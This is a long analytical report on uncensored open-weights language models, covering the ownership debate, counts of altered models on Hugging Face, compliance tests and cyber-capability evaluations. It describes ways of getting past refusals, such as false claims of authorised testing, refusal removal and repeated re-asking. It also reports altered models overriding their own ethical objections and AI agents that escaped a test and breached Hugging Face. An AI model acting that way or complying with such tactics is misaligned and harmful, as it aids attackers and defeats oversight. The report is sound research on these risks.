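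The comparison is right about responsibility. A person who uses a model to commit fraud is responsible for the fraud, and nobody expects a knife maker to approve each cut. The comparison also explains why a refusal is more irritating on one's own laptop than on a company's website. Someone who writes a violent story on their own computer harms nobody.

The comparison with a knife works less well because a model may explain something the user could not otherwise have worked out, whereas a knife gives its owner no new knowledge. Finding out how often this happens with dangerous subjects requires testing. Hunter worries more that models will encourage harmful plans. He described altered models that called a plan to build a bomb a great idea, and feared the effect on someone with no other social contact.

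Hartford's example of the car partly counts against him, because drivers need licences and cars carry number plates. GPT-4's defence of his post relied on the fact that society allows driving but sets rules and punishes people who break them. Such rules work only if someone can detect the offence and identify the offender. Other people can see a car on the road, but a model can run offline without anyone except the user knowing what it was asked. A search engine also differs from an offline model, since the company that runs it can filter results and notice suspicious patterns.

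The ownership argument also justifies less than its supporters need, because it covers changing a copy of a model on your own computer but not publishing that copy for strangers. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, makes this distinction in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. He accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but considers distributing altered models on a mass scale to be different, and calls such models "a natural magnet for the bad guys". Hugging Face listed more than 6,500 of them in July 2026.

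New tools have narrowed that gap. NPR reports that removing refusals once took a specialist, but that someone with a $400 laptop can now do it in minutes. If so, ready-made copies matter less than they did in 2023. They still matter to people who would not bother to make their own, and they matter for models with hundreds of billions of parameters, which are too large for such a laptop.

Yannic Kilcher, a founder of OpenAssistant, also thought distribution was the problem, but he meant the distribution of a model's output. He told Thompson that he could keep 10,000 fake news articles on his hard drive and nobody would care. He thought the harm came when they reached the public, so he wanted platforms such as Facebook and Twitter to deal with it. This is a reasonable answer for misinformation, which needs an audience, but instructions for making a weapon can cause harm even if only one person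 reads them.

### Copies that nobody can recall

In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published the weights of WizardLM 2, then deleted them within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output. 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that people had already downloaded the model and posted it elsewhere. Because of those copies, Microsoft could not undo the release.

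Both sides appeal to this fact. Hartford told Thompson that uncensored models were as inevitable as the printing press and the car, and that "nobody can stop this". Critics see the same permanence as a reason to be careful before publishing. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models without guardrails do not outweigh the risks, and stresses that developers lose control of a model when they release it. Her view appears in 何 (2026), *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現*, a Taiwanese summary of the Transformer article.

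If Hartford is right that others will always remove the refusals, then the company that publishes the original weights bears more responsibility. A company that expects someone to strip its model's safeguards within days has to judge the release by what the stripped model could do. An article in CTC Sentinel (2026), a counter-terrorism journal published at West Point, comes close to this position. It argues that guardrails are the part of a model that people can most fairly hold developers accountable for, since developers can test and improve them between releases. It adds that if a model has dangerous abilities but no robust guardrails, its developer must also consider whether to release it at all. The article's tests of altered open-weights models found almost no guardrails.

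Supporters of open weights reply that caution has drawbacks. Wright (2026), in *AI’s ‘Abliteration’ Problem Is Bigger Than China*, quotes a July 2026 open letter by Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia. Huang wrote that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying to train their own. He also argued that safeguards improve when many researchers can examine a model. Someone could accept this defence of open weights and still dislike uncensored models. But a company that publishes weights has no reliable way to allow the uses Huang describes while preventing the ones Flick fears.

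### Composability

Hartford's last and most technical reason was that he wanted "composable alignment", in which each builder or user adds the values they choose to a shared model. He argued that this must start from an instruction-tuned model with no built-in values. Otherwise, every builder would have to work against OpenAI's choices before adding different ones.

Some companies have built products on models without the usual guardrails. In a column reposted by Low (2024), Jerry Meng, who runs the companion app Kindroid, said he starts from such a model to give users the most freedom to shape a companion's personality. He wants the same system to suit both a New York artist and someone from the Deep South.

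Microsoft ran the clearest test of composability. *Introducing MAI-DS-R1* (Hassan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 350,000 examples covering topics that R1 had blocked, plus 110,000 safety examples. Some of the safety examples came from CoCoNot, the dataset that Olmo 3's developers also used to teach refusal.

Microsoft's model answered 99.3% of 3,300 questions on the blocked topics, compared with 99.1% for R1 1776 and about 45% for the original R1. On a standard set of 320 harmful requests, it produced harmful content at most half as often as either of the others. The evidence is weaker because Microsoft tested its own product and used one of its AI models to grade the quality of the answers. Still, the size of the difference suggests that developers can remove one set of refusals and strengthen another in the same model.

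This result supports Hartford's goal but not his method. Microsoft started from R1 as DeepSeek had published it, rather than from a model stripped of refusals, and changed both kinds of behaviour together. A builder who wants different values therefore does not always need to start from an uncensored model.

Adding values also takes much more work than leaving them out. Microsoft had a team of specialists and 460,000 examples, while someone who downloads an uncensored model can use it without adding anything. Critics can reasonably expect that few users will add values, although nobody in this debate offers a count. The start-up that sells an altered GLM-5.3 does keep its model from writing text about child sexual abuse or self-harm. But Hartford's argument treats an uncensored model as a foundation for something else, and people download the model before anything has been built on it.

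Andrew Arditi, whose research helped to explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn." According to 何, Arditi would like researchers to look for a middle way between models that only their developers control and models with almost no limits, by studying how to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards. Microsoft's version of R1 is one example of what this could look like.

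### Interested witnesses

Many of the people quoted in this debate have something to sell or defend. Schwartz's company and CrowdStrike both sell AI security. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, warned in Transformer that near-frontier abilities were now available to anyone "with no guardrails". Weidmann develops a tool that removes refusals. Hartford received money from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, according to 404 Media's *Andreessen Horowitz Funds Uncensored AI*. Nvidia sells the chips that run open-weights models, and Anthropic, which has published warnings about GLM-5.3, sells a closed model that competes with it. Wright suspects that American companies' alarm over open models has at least as much to do with domestic competition as with safety.

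Having investors does not make Hartford's arguments any better or worse, but these interests matter when someone makes a factual claim that others cannot check. Weidmann says most of the demand for models without safeguards comes from legitimate research. He may be right, but these models run on private computers and nobody has records of their use. Evidence of misuse is also limited. NPR found people who said they had used altered models for pornography, and one person in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an uncensored AI. Such anecdotes show that some people want to misuse the models, but not how many do or whether they got useful answers.

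Testimony is better evidence of people's motives than of the models' effects. It shows that some makers of uncensored models care about principles such as free speech and ownership, and that some critics accept that the models have good uses. It doesn't show whether the benefits exceed the harm, because no witness has measured either. Better measurements would not end the whole dispute, because part of it is about who should hold power. Weidmann, for example, fears that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, existing power structures will last forever.

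### Misuse and misalignment

Arguments about uncensored models often mix the fear of misuse, in which a person with a harmful aim gets a model to help, with the fear of misalignment, in which the model itself pursues aims its developers did not intend. Uncensored models provide direct evidence about misuse, because their makers design them to carry out requests that other models decline. Researchers can ask one for help with something dangerous and see whether it complies and whether its help is useful.

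An uncensored model's compliance is not evidence that it has bad aims of its own. Weidmann says that removing a model's safeguards "turns a model into an answering machine", and on this view the purpose comes from the user. Even the cheerful encouragement that Hunter described may just be the eagerness to please that developers train into assistants, without the safeguards that would restrain it.

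Uncensored models bear on misalignment less directly, by showing that people can remove trained values. In September 2026 Anthropic removed the refusals from a copy of GLM-5.3 and ran both versions on three public tests of whether models refuse dangerous requests. According to Wright, the original scored about 90% on each test and the altered copy scored 3%, 2% and 12%. The alteration did not significantly reduce the model's other abilities. If a developer relies on trained values to keep a capable model from acting badly, copies that other people have altered may lack that protection.

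The evidence is about refusals, however. A model's values could also include things such as honesty or a willingness to be switched off, and it could stop refusing requests without losing these. When 404 Media's reporter asked one of Hartford's later models for a plan to persecute a religious minority, the model first explained why the request was wrong and offered ideas only when the reporter pressed it. Anthropic published a similar example in which the altered GLM-5.3 was asked to help "kill people". The model raised ethical objections in its written reasoning, then dismissed them and tried to help.

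In both cases the model could still produce moral objections, but they no longer determined its behavior. This fits the earlier finding that a fine-tuned model's internal activity can still mark a request as harmful after its refusals have weakened. These are two hand-picked examples, though, and a model's written reasoning does not always accurately describe how it reached its answer.

An uncensored model could also be misaligned in the way GPT-4o was after training on insecure code, depending on how its maker trained it.

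## Counts and tests of the uncensored models in circulation

Three studies have counted the uncensored models on Hugging Face, and two also tested a sample. The totals range from about 8,600 to 12,400, but the studies cover different periods and count different things.

### Three searches

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) counted uncensored models up to July 2025 in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*. They could not test every model on Hugging Face, because it already held more than 700,000 a year earlier and each takes at least ten minutes to install. They searched for 15 terms such as "uncensored" and "NSFW", and for 41 well-known model names. With some additions from a directory and from AI applications, the searches produced 17,104 candidates.

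The team then linked each candidate to the models and datasets it was made from. It trained a neural network on 2,436 models that people had labelled, half of them uncensored, and used the network to label the rest. If a model's description doesn't mention safeguards but names a toxic training dataset, the network can use that link to label the model as probably uncensored. The network classified 11,598 models as uncensored. In tests, its labels matched the human ones about 99% of the time, but the human labels were based on developers' own descriptions, which can be wrong.

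For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used a simpler search, collecting text-generating models whose names, tags or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", "jailbreak" or "roleplay". By 9 September 2025, the search had found 8,608 repositories (the folders in which Hugging Face stores a model's files) from 1,303 accounts.

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, covers January 2024 to early March 2026. The company searched for 55 terms, including Chinese and Japanese ones, and checked everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 candidates and rejected 30% as false matches. Nobody checked a sample of its decisions, so its error rate is unknown.

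| | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to July 2025 | Up to September 2025 | January 2024 to March 2026 |
| What counts | Any model without proper safeguards | Any model that matches a keyword | Models with deliberately altered safety behaviour, and their copies |
| Total | 11,598 | 8,608 | 12,360 |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | Not counted separately | 8,164 |

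Besides copies, the 10a Labs total includes 3,471 originals, 547 merged models and 178 datasets.

### Why the totals differ

Copies make the biggest difference to the counts. Most are quantized versions of an altered model that someone else had already published. Without compressed models, the list by Lin and colleagues shrinks to about 2,950, not far from the 3,471 originals that 10a Labs found over a later period. A headline figure of "more than 11,000 uncensored models" therefore consists mostly of copies of the same few thousand models.

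The definitions also differ, as Lin and colleagues include models that never had safeguards to remove. Seven of the ten most downloaded models on their list are original releases from Mistral and the research group EleutherAI, and these seven account for about 40% of the list's downloads. Mistral's seven-billion-parameter base model is the most popular, with almost 20 million downloads.

Mistral's own assistants, which are also on the list, are a harder case. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports that one of them, unmodified, refused only 16% to 18% of a standard set of harmful requests. Such a model can reasonably be called unsafe, but nobody uncensored it. The list also includes Perplexity's R1 1776, whose makers wanted to remove only Chinese state censorship.

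Role-play models add more uncertainty. Sokhansanj's keywords match any model that its maker describes as suited to role-play, whether or not the maker removed its refusals. Role-play models are a large group on the list by Lin and colleagues, where the descriptions of 3,446 models mention sexual or other adult role-play, compared with 413 that mention offensive cybersecurity.

All three searches can also miss models, because a maker can leave out the telltale words, share files privately or use another site. The counts are therefore too low for anyone who wants to include models shared elsewhere, and they also contain some models that weren't deliberately uncensored.

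### Growth and automation

The number of new models rose in all three studies, though not steadily. Lin and colleagues found 42 new uncensored models in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025, including copies. They date the first 36 models to 2 March 2022. That date is probably wrong, since *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) reports that Hugging Face gave all its oldest models the same creation date.

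Sokhansanj noticed a slowdown in mid-2025 and linked it to a shortage of notable new base models. Later that year a new program automated the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 originals a month in the 22 months before the program appeared and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts that had made at least one rose from roughly 640 to more than 1,055.

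Automation probably explains most, but not all, of this increase. The program accounted for 54% of the originals published in early 2026. If that share held for the whole period, people using other methods still made about 155 models a month, well above the earlier 89. The program's true share may be higher, because the makers of a fifth of all originals didn't state in the listings how they altered them.

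NPR reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by the same general method, up from about 600 in 2024. NPR's figure almost certainly includes copies, because 10a Labs had found only 3,471 originals of all kinds by March.

### Which models people alter

Llama was long the usual starting point, but Qwen has caught up. The table shows each family's share of the models in each study. The figures for 10a Labs are estimates because the company reports shares within groups, such as Llama's share of Western models, rather than shares of all models.

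| Family | Lin and colleagues | Sokhansanj, before March 2025 | Sokhansanj, from March 2025 | 10a Labs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama (Meta) | 53% | 66% | 45% | About 30% |
| Qwen (Alibaba) | 10% | 17% | 32% | About 30% |
| Gemma (Google) | – | 4% | 12% | About 10% |
| Mistral | 22% | 4% | 3% | About 9% |

The disagreement over Mistral shows how rough these figures are. Lin and colleagues relied on the technical design stated in a model's configuration file, which only 5,294 of their models had. Sokhansanj also used names and tags. Neither method is fully reliable, because developers reuse one another's designs and people who alter models often rename them.

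Overall, 10a Labs traces 57% of the models to Western developers and 38% to Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in spring 2025, and has since stayed between 43% and 51%. The company found no sign that makers in general prefer Chinese models. They seem to choose Qwen because it is widely used, as they did with Llama earlier.

They also choose models that ordinary computers can run. In Sokhansanj's collection, the most common size by far is about eight billion parameters, and 41% of the models that 10a Labs found have between three and eight billion.

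### How often released models comply

A model with "uncensored" in its name may still refuse requests. Lin and colleagues sent 55 harmful requests to 84 models they had classed as uncensored and to 22 others. They counted a reply as an answer if it contained none of 227 common refusal phrases, such as "As an AI language model, I cannot". By this measure, the uncensored models answered 69.3% of requests and the others 23.1%.

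A reply without a refusal phrase may still be harmless. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* compared a test for refusal phrases with a safety classifier on 91,090 replies to harmful requests, and the two gave different results for about 11%. Nearly all of these replies contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by the classifier. Lin and colleagues therefore also had two AI judges score each reply's harmfulness from 1 to 5. The uncensored models averaged just over 4 and the others just under 2, so the groups differ in more than wording.

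The team also compared altered models with the models they were made from.

| How the maker produced the model | Source models: requests answered | New models: requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Training or fine-tuning | 20.6% | 77.6% |
| Direct editing of the parameters | 12.5% | 68.0% |
| Merging several models | 62.5% | 65.8% |
| Compression | 71.9% | 68.1% |

Fine-tuning and direct editing remove refusals. Merging and compression mostly start from models that have already lost them, and neither method restores refusals. Only 12 new models of each kind were tested, too few to rank the methods.

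*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports a larger gap between modified and unmodified models. Sokhansanj gave 50 requests to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones, and GPT-5 judged the replies. With vague or partial answers counted as compliance, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Compliance with requests for harmful instructions, such as a phishing script, rose from almost zero to more than 75%, one of the largest increases. The smallest increase was for requests for biased content.

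The choice of judge affects these rates. In a preprint of *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj used a DeepSeek student model to judge the same 25 models, and the averages were 74.1% and 18.8%. He later checked both judges against his own verdicts on 300 replies. GPT-5 agreed with him 99.7% of the time on whether a model had complied, and the DeepSeek model agreed 89.0% of the time.

In the preprint, one altered model complied with 96% of requests and another, made from a Llama model, with 35%. An unmodified 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1 complied with 41%, while the four other unmodified models complied with 20% or less. The distilled model's higher rate fits the earlier finding by Kini and colleagues that distilled reasoning models are less safe than ordinary assistants from the same families.

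Size made little visible difference. Three altered models with 14 billion parameters complied with 59%, 67% and 88% of requests, while the two largest, with 51 and 70 billion, complied with 35% and 57%. However, both of the largest were Llama derivatives, and 20 models are too few to separate the effects of size, family and method. Sokhansanj also favoured the largest and most recent models in each family rather than choosing at random.

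"Unsafe" covers a wide range of requests in this test. Sokhansanj wrote some requests to match European or Chinese regulations, and one is for a poem in praise of Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. A model that writes the poem counts as complying with an unsafe request, just as if it had explained how to make an illegal drug. The 80.0% is an average over this mixture, so it doesn't measure the chance of getting help with a serious crime.

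The 80.0% and 19.2% figures come from the original *Uncensored AI in the Wild* article, published in October 2025. The journal published a two-page correction on 14 January 2026, but Drexel University's catalogue entry for the correction has no details of what changed.

In Anthropic's test, described earlier, an altered GLM-5.3 had lost more of its refusals than the average model in either study. The averages include old, poorly made and mislabelled models, so they probably understate what a careful maker can achieve. Both studies also measured only whether the models would answer, not whether the answers were accurate enough to help anyone.

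### Copies and takedowns

After someone publishes an altered model, other people quantize it, package it for programs that run models on home computers, and republish it under their own accounts. 10a Labs counts an average of 2.4 such copies per original.

Of the accounts that published originals, 61% published just one, and only 24% also published copies. Copying is far more concentrated, with three accounts publishing 52% of all copies and the largest alone publishing 36%. That account takes requests from users and has had about 3,000 discussions with them.

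Takedowns are weak because Hugging Face would have to find and delete every version of a model. Other accounts made about 1,800 copies of one maker's 192 original models, or roughly nine for each. People could still download these copies if Hugging Face deleted the originals. Hugging Face also can't remove copies hosted elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found that a third of the models on their list were also on at least one of five other hosting sites, mostly on two Chinese ones.

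Hugging Face does not appear to delete many of these models. In the same study, 16.5% of the models carried its "Not-For-All-Audience" label, which warns visitors but leaves the model online. Lin and colleagues interpret the label as a flag for breaking Hugging Face's content policy.

The account with the second-most copies, 936, has disappeared from Hugging Face since 10a Labs collected its data. 10a Labs writes that other copies of these models remain elsewhere, which is plausible, but it does not report how many it could still find.

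A few accounts make most of the copies, so 10a Labs argues that changes at those accounts would affect the supply more than action against individual makers. That is probably true in the short run, but other people could take over, because quantizing a model is routine and Hugging Face itself offers a service that does it. At least one of the three accounts also publishes mostly ordinary models, and only 6% of its more than 26,000 models are uncensored.

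### What downloads measure

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* reports 43.1 million total downloads of uncensored models, close to the 38.4 million for a single ordinary assistant, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Five accounts served 60.6% of the 43.1 million. The article's abstract instead attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be about 65 accounts.

The number of users could also be much lower or much higher than the number of downloads. According to Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats*, the company's servers count requests for certain files and receive no information from the user. Someone who rents a new cloud computer every day and loads the same model each time adds to the count every day. But a company can download a model once and serve it to thousands of customers, or one person can pass the files to others.

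The counts also have gaps and errors. Sokhansanj could not get figures for 837 repositories. In a Hugging Face forum thread, *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models*, users report that all-time totals fell, which could not happen if they were simple running counts. One reply suggests treating the drops as revisions.

It is unclear whether people mostly download quantized or full-precision models. Sokhansanj reports that quantized models received only 10.1% of downloads, and concludes that people prefer full-precision models because these are easier to modify further. The figure is probably much too low, because he inferred precision from labels and counted models without a label as full precision. The account with the most downloads, 21.5% of the total, is also the one that 10a Labs identifies as the largest publisher of quantized copies.

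### Applications built on uncensored models

Applications are better evidence of use, because a developer has to choose a model and build something with it. 10a Labs found 1,643 projects on GitHub that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots made up 37% of them, and cybersecurity tools and document-processing tools made up 16% each.

The company classed 25% of the projects as explicitly malicious because their developers designed them for hacking, fraud, malware or content that depends on the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous because people could use them for good or harmful purposes. It classed none as simply legitimate, although a program that summarises documents on a private computer could well be legitimate.

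Lin and colleagues reached a very different figure, judging only 14 (6%) of 229 GitHub projects built on models from their list to be malicious. All 14 were for adult role-play or storytelling, and one imitated Hitler. Lin's team thought most of the other projects had benign purposes. The two studies covered different periods and used different searches, but much of the gap probably comes from how each defined "malicious".

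New projects became more common before the automated removal of refusals did. 10a Labs counted about 30 a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 by late 2025, with growth accelerating from mid-2025. It attributes the growth to software that lets people install a model with one command. One family of uncensored models that is available this way by default appears in 30% of the projects. A larger supply of models therefore doesn't by itself lead to more use. Most of the projects seem obscure, since together they have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes), an average of seven each.

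Some uncensored models also run behind paid websites. By checking settings pages, user discussions and network traffic, Lin and colleagues identified 52 web services that used models from their list. Of these, 37 offered adult role-play and ten offered help with hacking or malicious code, and some offered more than one kind of service. The team calls all of these services malicious, which is a broad use of the word when it covers erotic fiction between adults. But the role-play group includes Muah.AI, which reportedly hosted scenarios involving child sexual abuse. Muah.AI had more than 14,000 active users according to its own chat server, where the team found 183 accounts whose holders said they had paid.

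The same team searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that mentioned models from its list. Twenty advertised applications. In the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free substitute for the criminal chatbots on sale. The sellers of one such chatbot, WormGPT, said it ran on GPT-J, an early base model from EleutherAI. If that was true, nobody had to remove its refusals, because GPT-J had never been trained to refuse.

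## Evidence on harm from capability tests and incident reports

An uncensored model increases harm only if it gives someone help they could not easily have got elsewhere. Compliance rates do not measure this, because they show only whether a model answers. Tests of what open-weights models can do, mostly in hacking, and the few published details of real attacks are better evidence, though still not conclusive.

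### Marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) proposed judging open-weights models by their marginal risk, the harm that a release makes possible beyond what existing tools already allow. An analyst using this framework first describes a specific threat, then establishes how serious it is without open models and how well current defences handle it. The analyst next presents evidence that open models make the threat worse, then assesses how easily defences could adapt and states what remains uncertain.

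Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier research on several kinds of misuse could not show how much risk open models added, often because the studies had not compared the models with what was already available. If a chatbot explains something about a dangerous pathogen, for example, a researcher still has to check whether a web search would have given the same explanation.

The answer also changes over time. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before anyone else knew of it would have counted as serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every security scanner detects Log4Shell.

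For an uncensored model, the comparison can be written as a simple formula. Let $c$ be the share of harmful requests that a model carries out, $q$ the chance that its help works, and $b$ the chance that the person would succeed with the best other tool available. The gain from removing refusals is then

$$\Delta = c_{\text{altered}}\,q - \max(c_{\text{original}}\,q,\; b)$$

Suppose the model's help works 20% of the time, and removing refusals raises compliance from 10% to 95%. If the person has no other useful tool, their chance of success rises from 2% to 19%, a gain of 17 percentage points. The gain is only one point if the original model already complied with 90% of requests, or if another tool already gave the person an 18% chance of success.

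These numbers are invented, and the formula leaves out two practical factors. People can reword a refused request and try again, so $c_{\text{original}}$ is too low to reflect how useful the original model is to them. They also risk losing their account or being identified when they use a company's service, but not when they run a model on their own machine.

Marginal risk has a weakness as a policy guide, because each release raises the baseline for the next. If ten releases each add one point of risk, each may look harmless even though total risk has risen by ten points.

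### OpenAI's worst-case test

OpenAI released the gpt-oss models, its first open-weights language models since GPT-2, in August 2025. Testing only whether the released models refused harmful requests would have revealed little about the risk, since anyone could retrain them. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) therefore trained gpt-oss as a capable attacker might, to be as good as possible at risky biology tasks, with access to a web browser, and at hacking puzzles like those in security competitions.

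The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. Compared with other open-weights models, it might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the state of the art by much. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the weights.

The design suits the question well because the team tried to add skill as well as remove refusals, and compared the result with both closed and open alternatives. But OpenAI was testing its own product against a danger level it had set itself, and its conclusion holds only for the models and training methods of 2025.

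### How far open models trail closed ones

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a broader comparison in July 2026. The institute tested two Chinese open-weights models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that performed about as well.

The first test had 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. The easiest needed only a general technical background, and the hardest would normally need someone with more than ten years' experience in security. With five attempts at each task, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models released four months before it, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model released five months before it.

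For the second test, AISI's experts built simulated computer networks with weaknesses for the models to exploit. The main one, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 machines. A full attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with the newer Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to keep a long plan going.

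AISI concluded that open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It regards the network results as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has fewer networks than tasks. The simulated companies had no security staff trying to stop the attack, and models faced no penalty for setting off alarms, so the results probably overstate how far a model would get against a well-defended target. But AISI thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get the best performance from them.

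A full-length run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model made less progress on "The Last Ones" than any of the others, but an attacker could run it about 70 times for the cost of one Claude run.

An open-weights model that is months behind closed ones can still add risk, because it lets people use a skill outside the control of companies that could otherwise monitor its use. AISI therefore treats the gap as time for defenders to prepare.

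### Exploits by GLM-5.3

The strongest evidence of dangerous ability in an open-weights model concerns GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, which Zhipu AI (Z.ai) launched on 14 August 2026. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares it with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but offered only to selected defenders because of its hacking skill. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) sets out both groups' results.

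| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts (12%) | 56 of 410 (14%), Mythos Preview |
| Anthropic: full takeover of open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6%, Mythos Preview |
| CAISI: ExploitBench | 61.1% | 100%, best American score |
| CAISI: ExploitGym | 9.4% | 44.4%, best American score |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make it do something its makers did not intend. In Anthropic's tests, the two models' results differ by six exploits in 410 attempts and two tasks in 100, so chance could explain both gaps. Anthropic sees the takeover result as a threshold because GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 had both scored zero.

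GLM-5.3 appears about equal to a closed American model in Anthropic's results, but far behind in CAISI's. Part of the difference comes from scoring. CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit, while Anthropic counted only complete exploits in each attempt. Anthropic also compared GLM-5.3 with a model from April, four months before GLM-5.3's launch, while CAISI compared it with the best American models available. CAISI estimated the overall gap at about four months, which is consistent with GLM-5.3 roughly matching the April model.

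A 12% success rate is more useful to an attacker than it sounds, because the attacker can keep trying. Ten independent attempts would give about a 72% chance of at least one success. The real chance is probably lower, since a model tends to keep succeeding on the same easy flaws and failing on the hard ones.

Anthropic also let its researchers work freely with GLM-5.3. One had the model examine a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. GLM-5.3 found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read a visitor's files. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. This was a single session run by a specialist, but it shows that the model can succeed outside a benchmark.

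The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on multi-stage cyberattacks. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the model completed 3 of 13 scenarios at least once, more than any open-weights model the company had tested before. This is a generous measure, because one success counts however many other attempts fail.

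Results of this kind go out of date within weeks. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that in July, American and British government testers found that another Chinese model, Kimi K3, could not run code of its own choosing on any of ExploitBench's 41 tasks. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, did so 20 times on average. Anyone relying on the July result would have underestimated the models people could download by September.

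### What removing refusals adds

All these tests measure $q$, the chance that a model's help works. The effect of uncensoring also depends on how often the original model refuses.

Fasano and colleagues tried three ways of getting past GLM-5.3's refusals in simulated attacks, with 50 runs for each. Falsely claiming that the work was an authorised exercise succeeded in 64% of runs. A second approach, available only to people who control how the model runs, succeeded in 92%. The third, using a copy of the model with its refusals removed, succeeded in all 50. According to Vonk, the false claim failed against Claude, and Claude's customers cannot use the other two approaches.

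The altered copy complied with every request only in these simulated attacks; it still refused a few on the three public tests described earlier. The original had refused most of the plain requests on those tests, so removing refusals made a very large difference to someone who asks bluntly, but a much smaller one to someone willing to lie about the purpose.

Altering GLM-5.3 cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and the company estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. Few people who want to misuse the model would need to pay even that, because altered copies were online within days of its release. Running a copy is harder because it requires data-centre hardware.

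Some models have hardly any refusals to remove. SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, tested GLM-5.2 on tasks in offensive hacking and in biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of them. For tasks like these, $c_{\text{original}}$ is already close to 1, so an uncensored version would add almost nothing to whatever risk comes from the model that Z.ai published.

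SaferAI's result doesn't hold for every request. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 would help develop exploits, but the model blocked some sensitive biology questions. It blocked fewer of these than comparable American models did, and it resisted jailbreaks somewhat better than other Chinese open-weights models. SaferAI and CAISI probably used different biology questions. If so, uncensoring GLM-5.2 could still make a difference in biology, even if it makes little difference in hacking.

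AISI had a similar experience in its own tests. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, and the testers simply asked again until it agreed.

### The models behind real attacks

Incident reports concern actual victims, but they rarely identify the model used. On 24 November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to closed ones. They were working faster, more cheaply and more persistently, but the centre saw no new kinds of attack. Good security practice would have stopped nearly all the attacks.

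On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*). The warning is evidence of a growing problem but not of what uncensored models contribute to it, because "AI-enabled" covers closed models, ordinary open models and uncensored ones.

No one appears to have published a count of how often investigators identify the model behind an attack. They can identify it when a company finds the activity in its own logs, when they obtain the attacker's files, or when malware contacts a particular model. In mid-2026, for instance, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and breached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI could name the model because it was running the test.

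In one well-documented case, which involved closed models, a hacker broke into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The research group OALABS obtained his working files. According to *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026), he had little skill and left his own CV on the machine he used for the attacks. His instructions were often vague, and Claude filled in the technical work.

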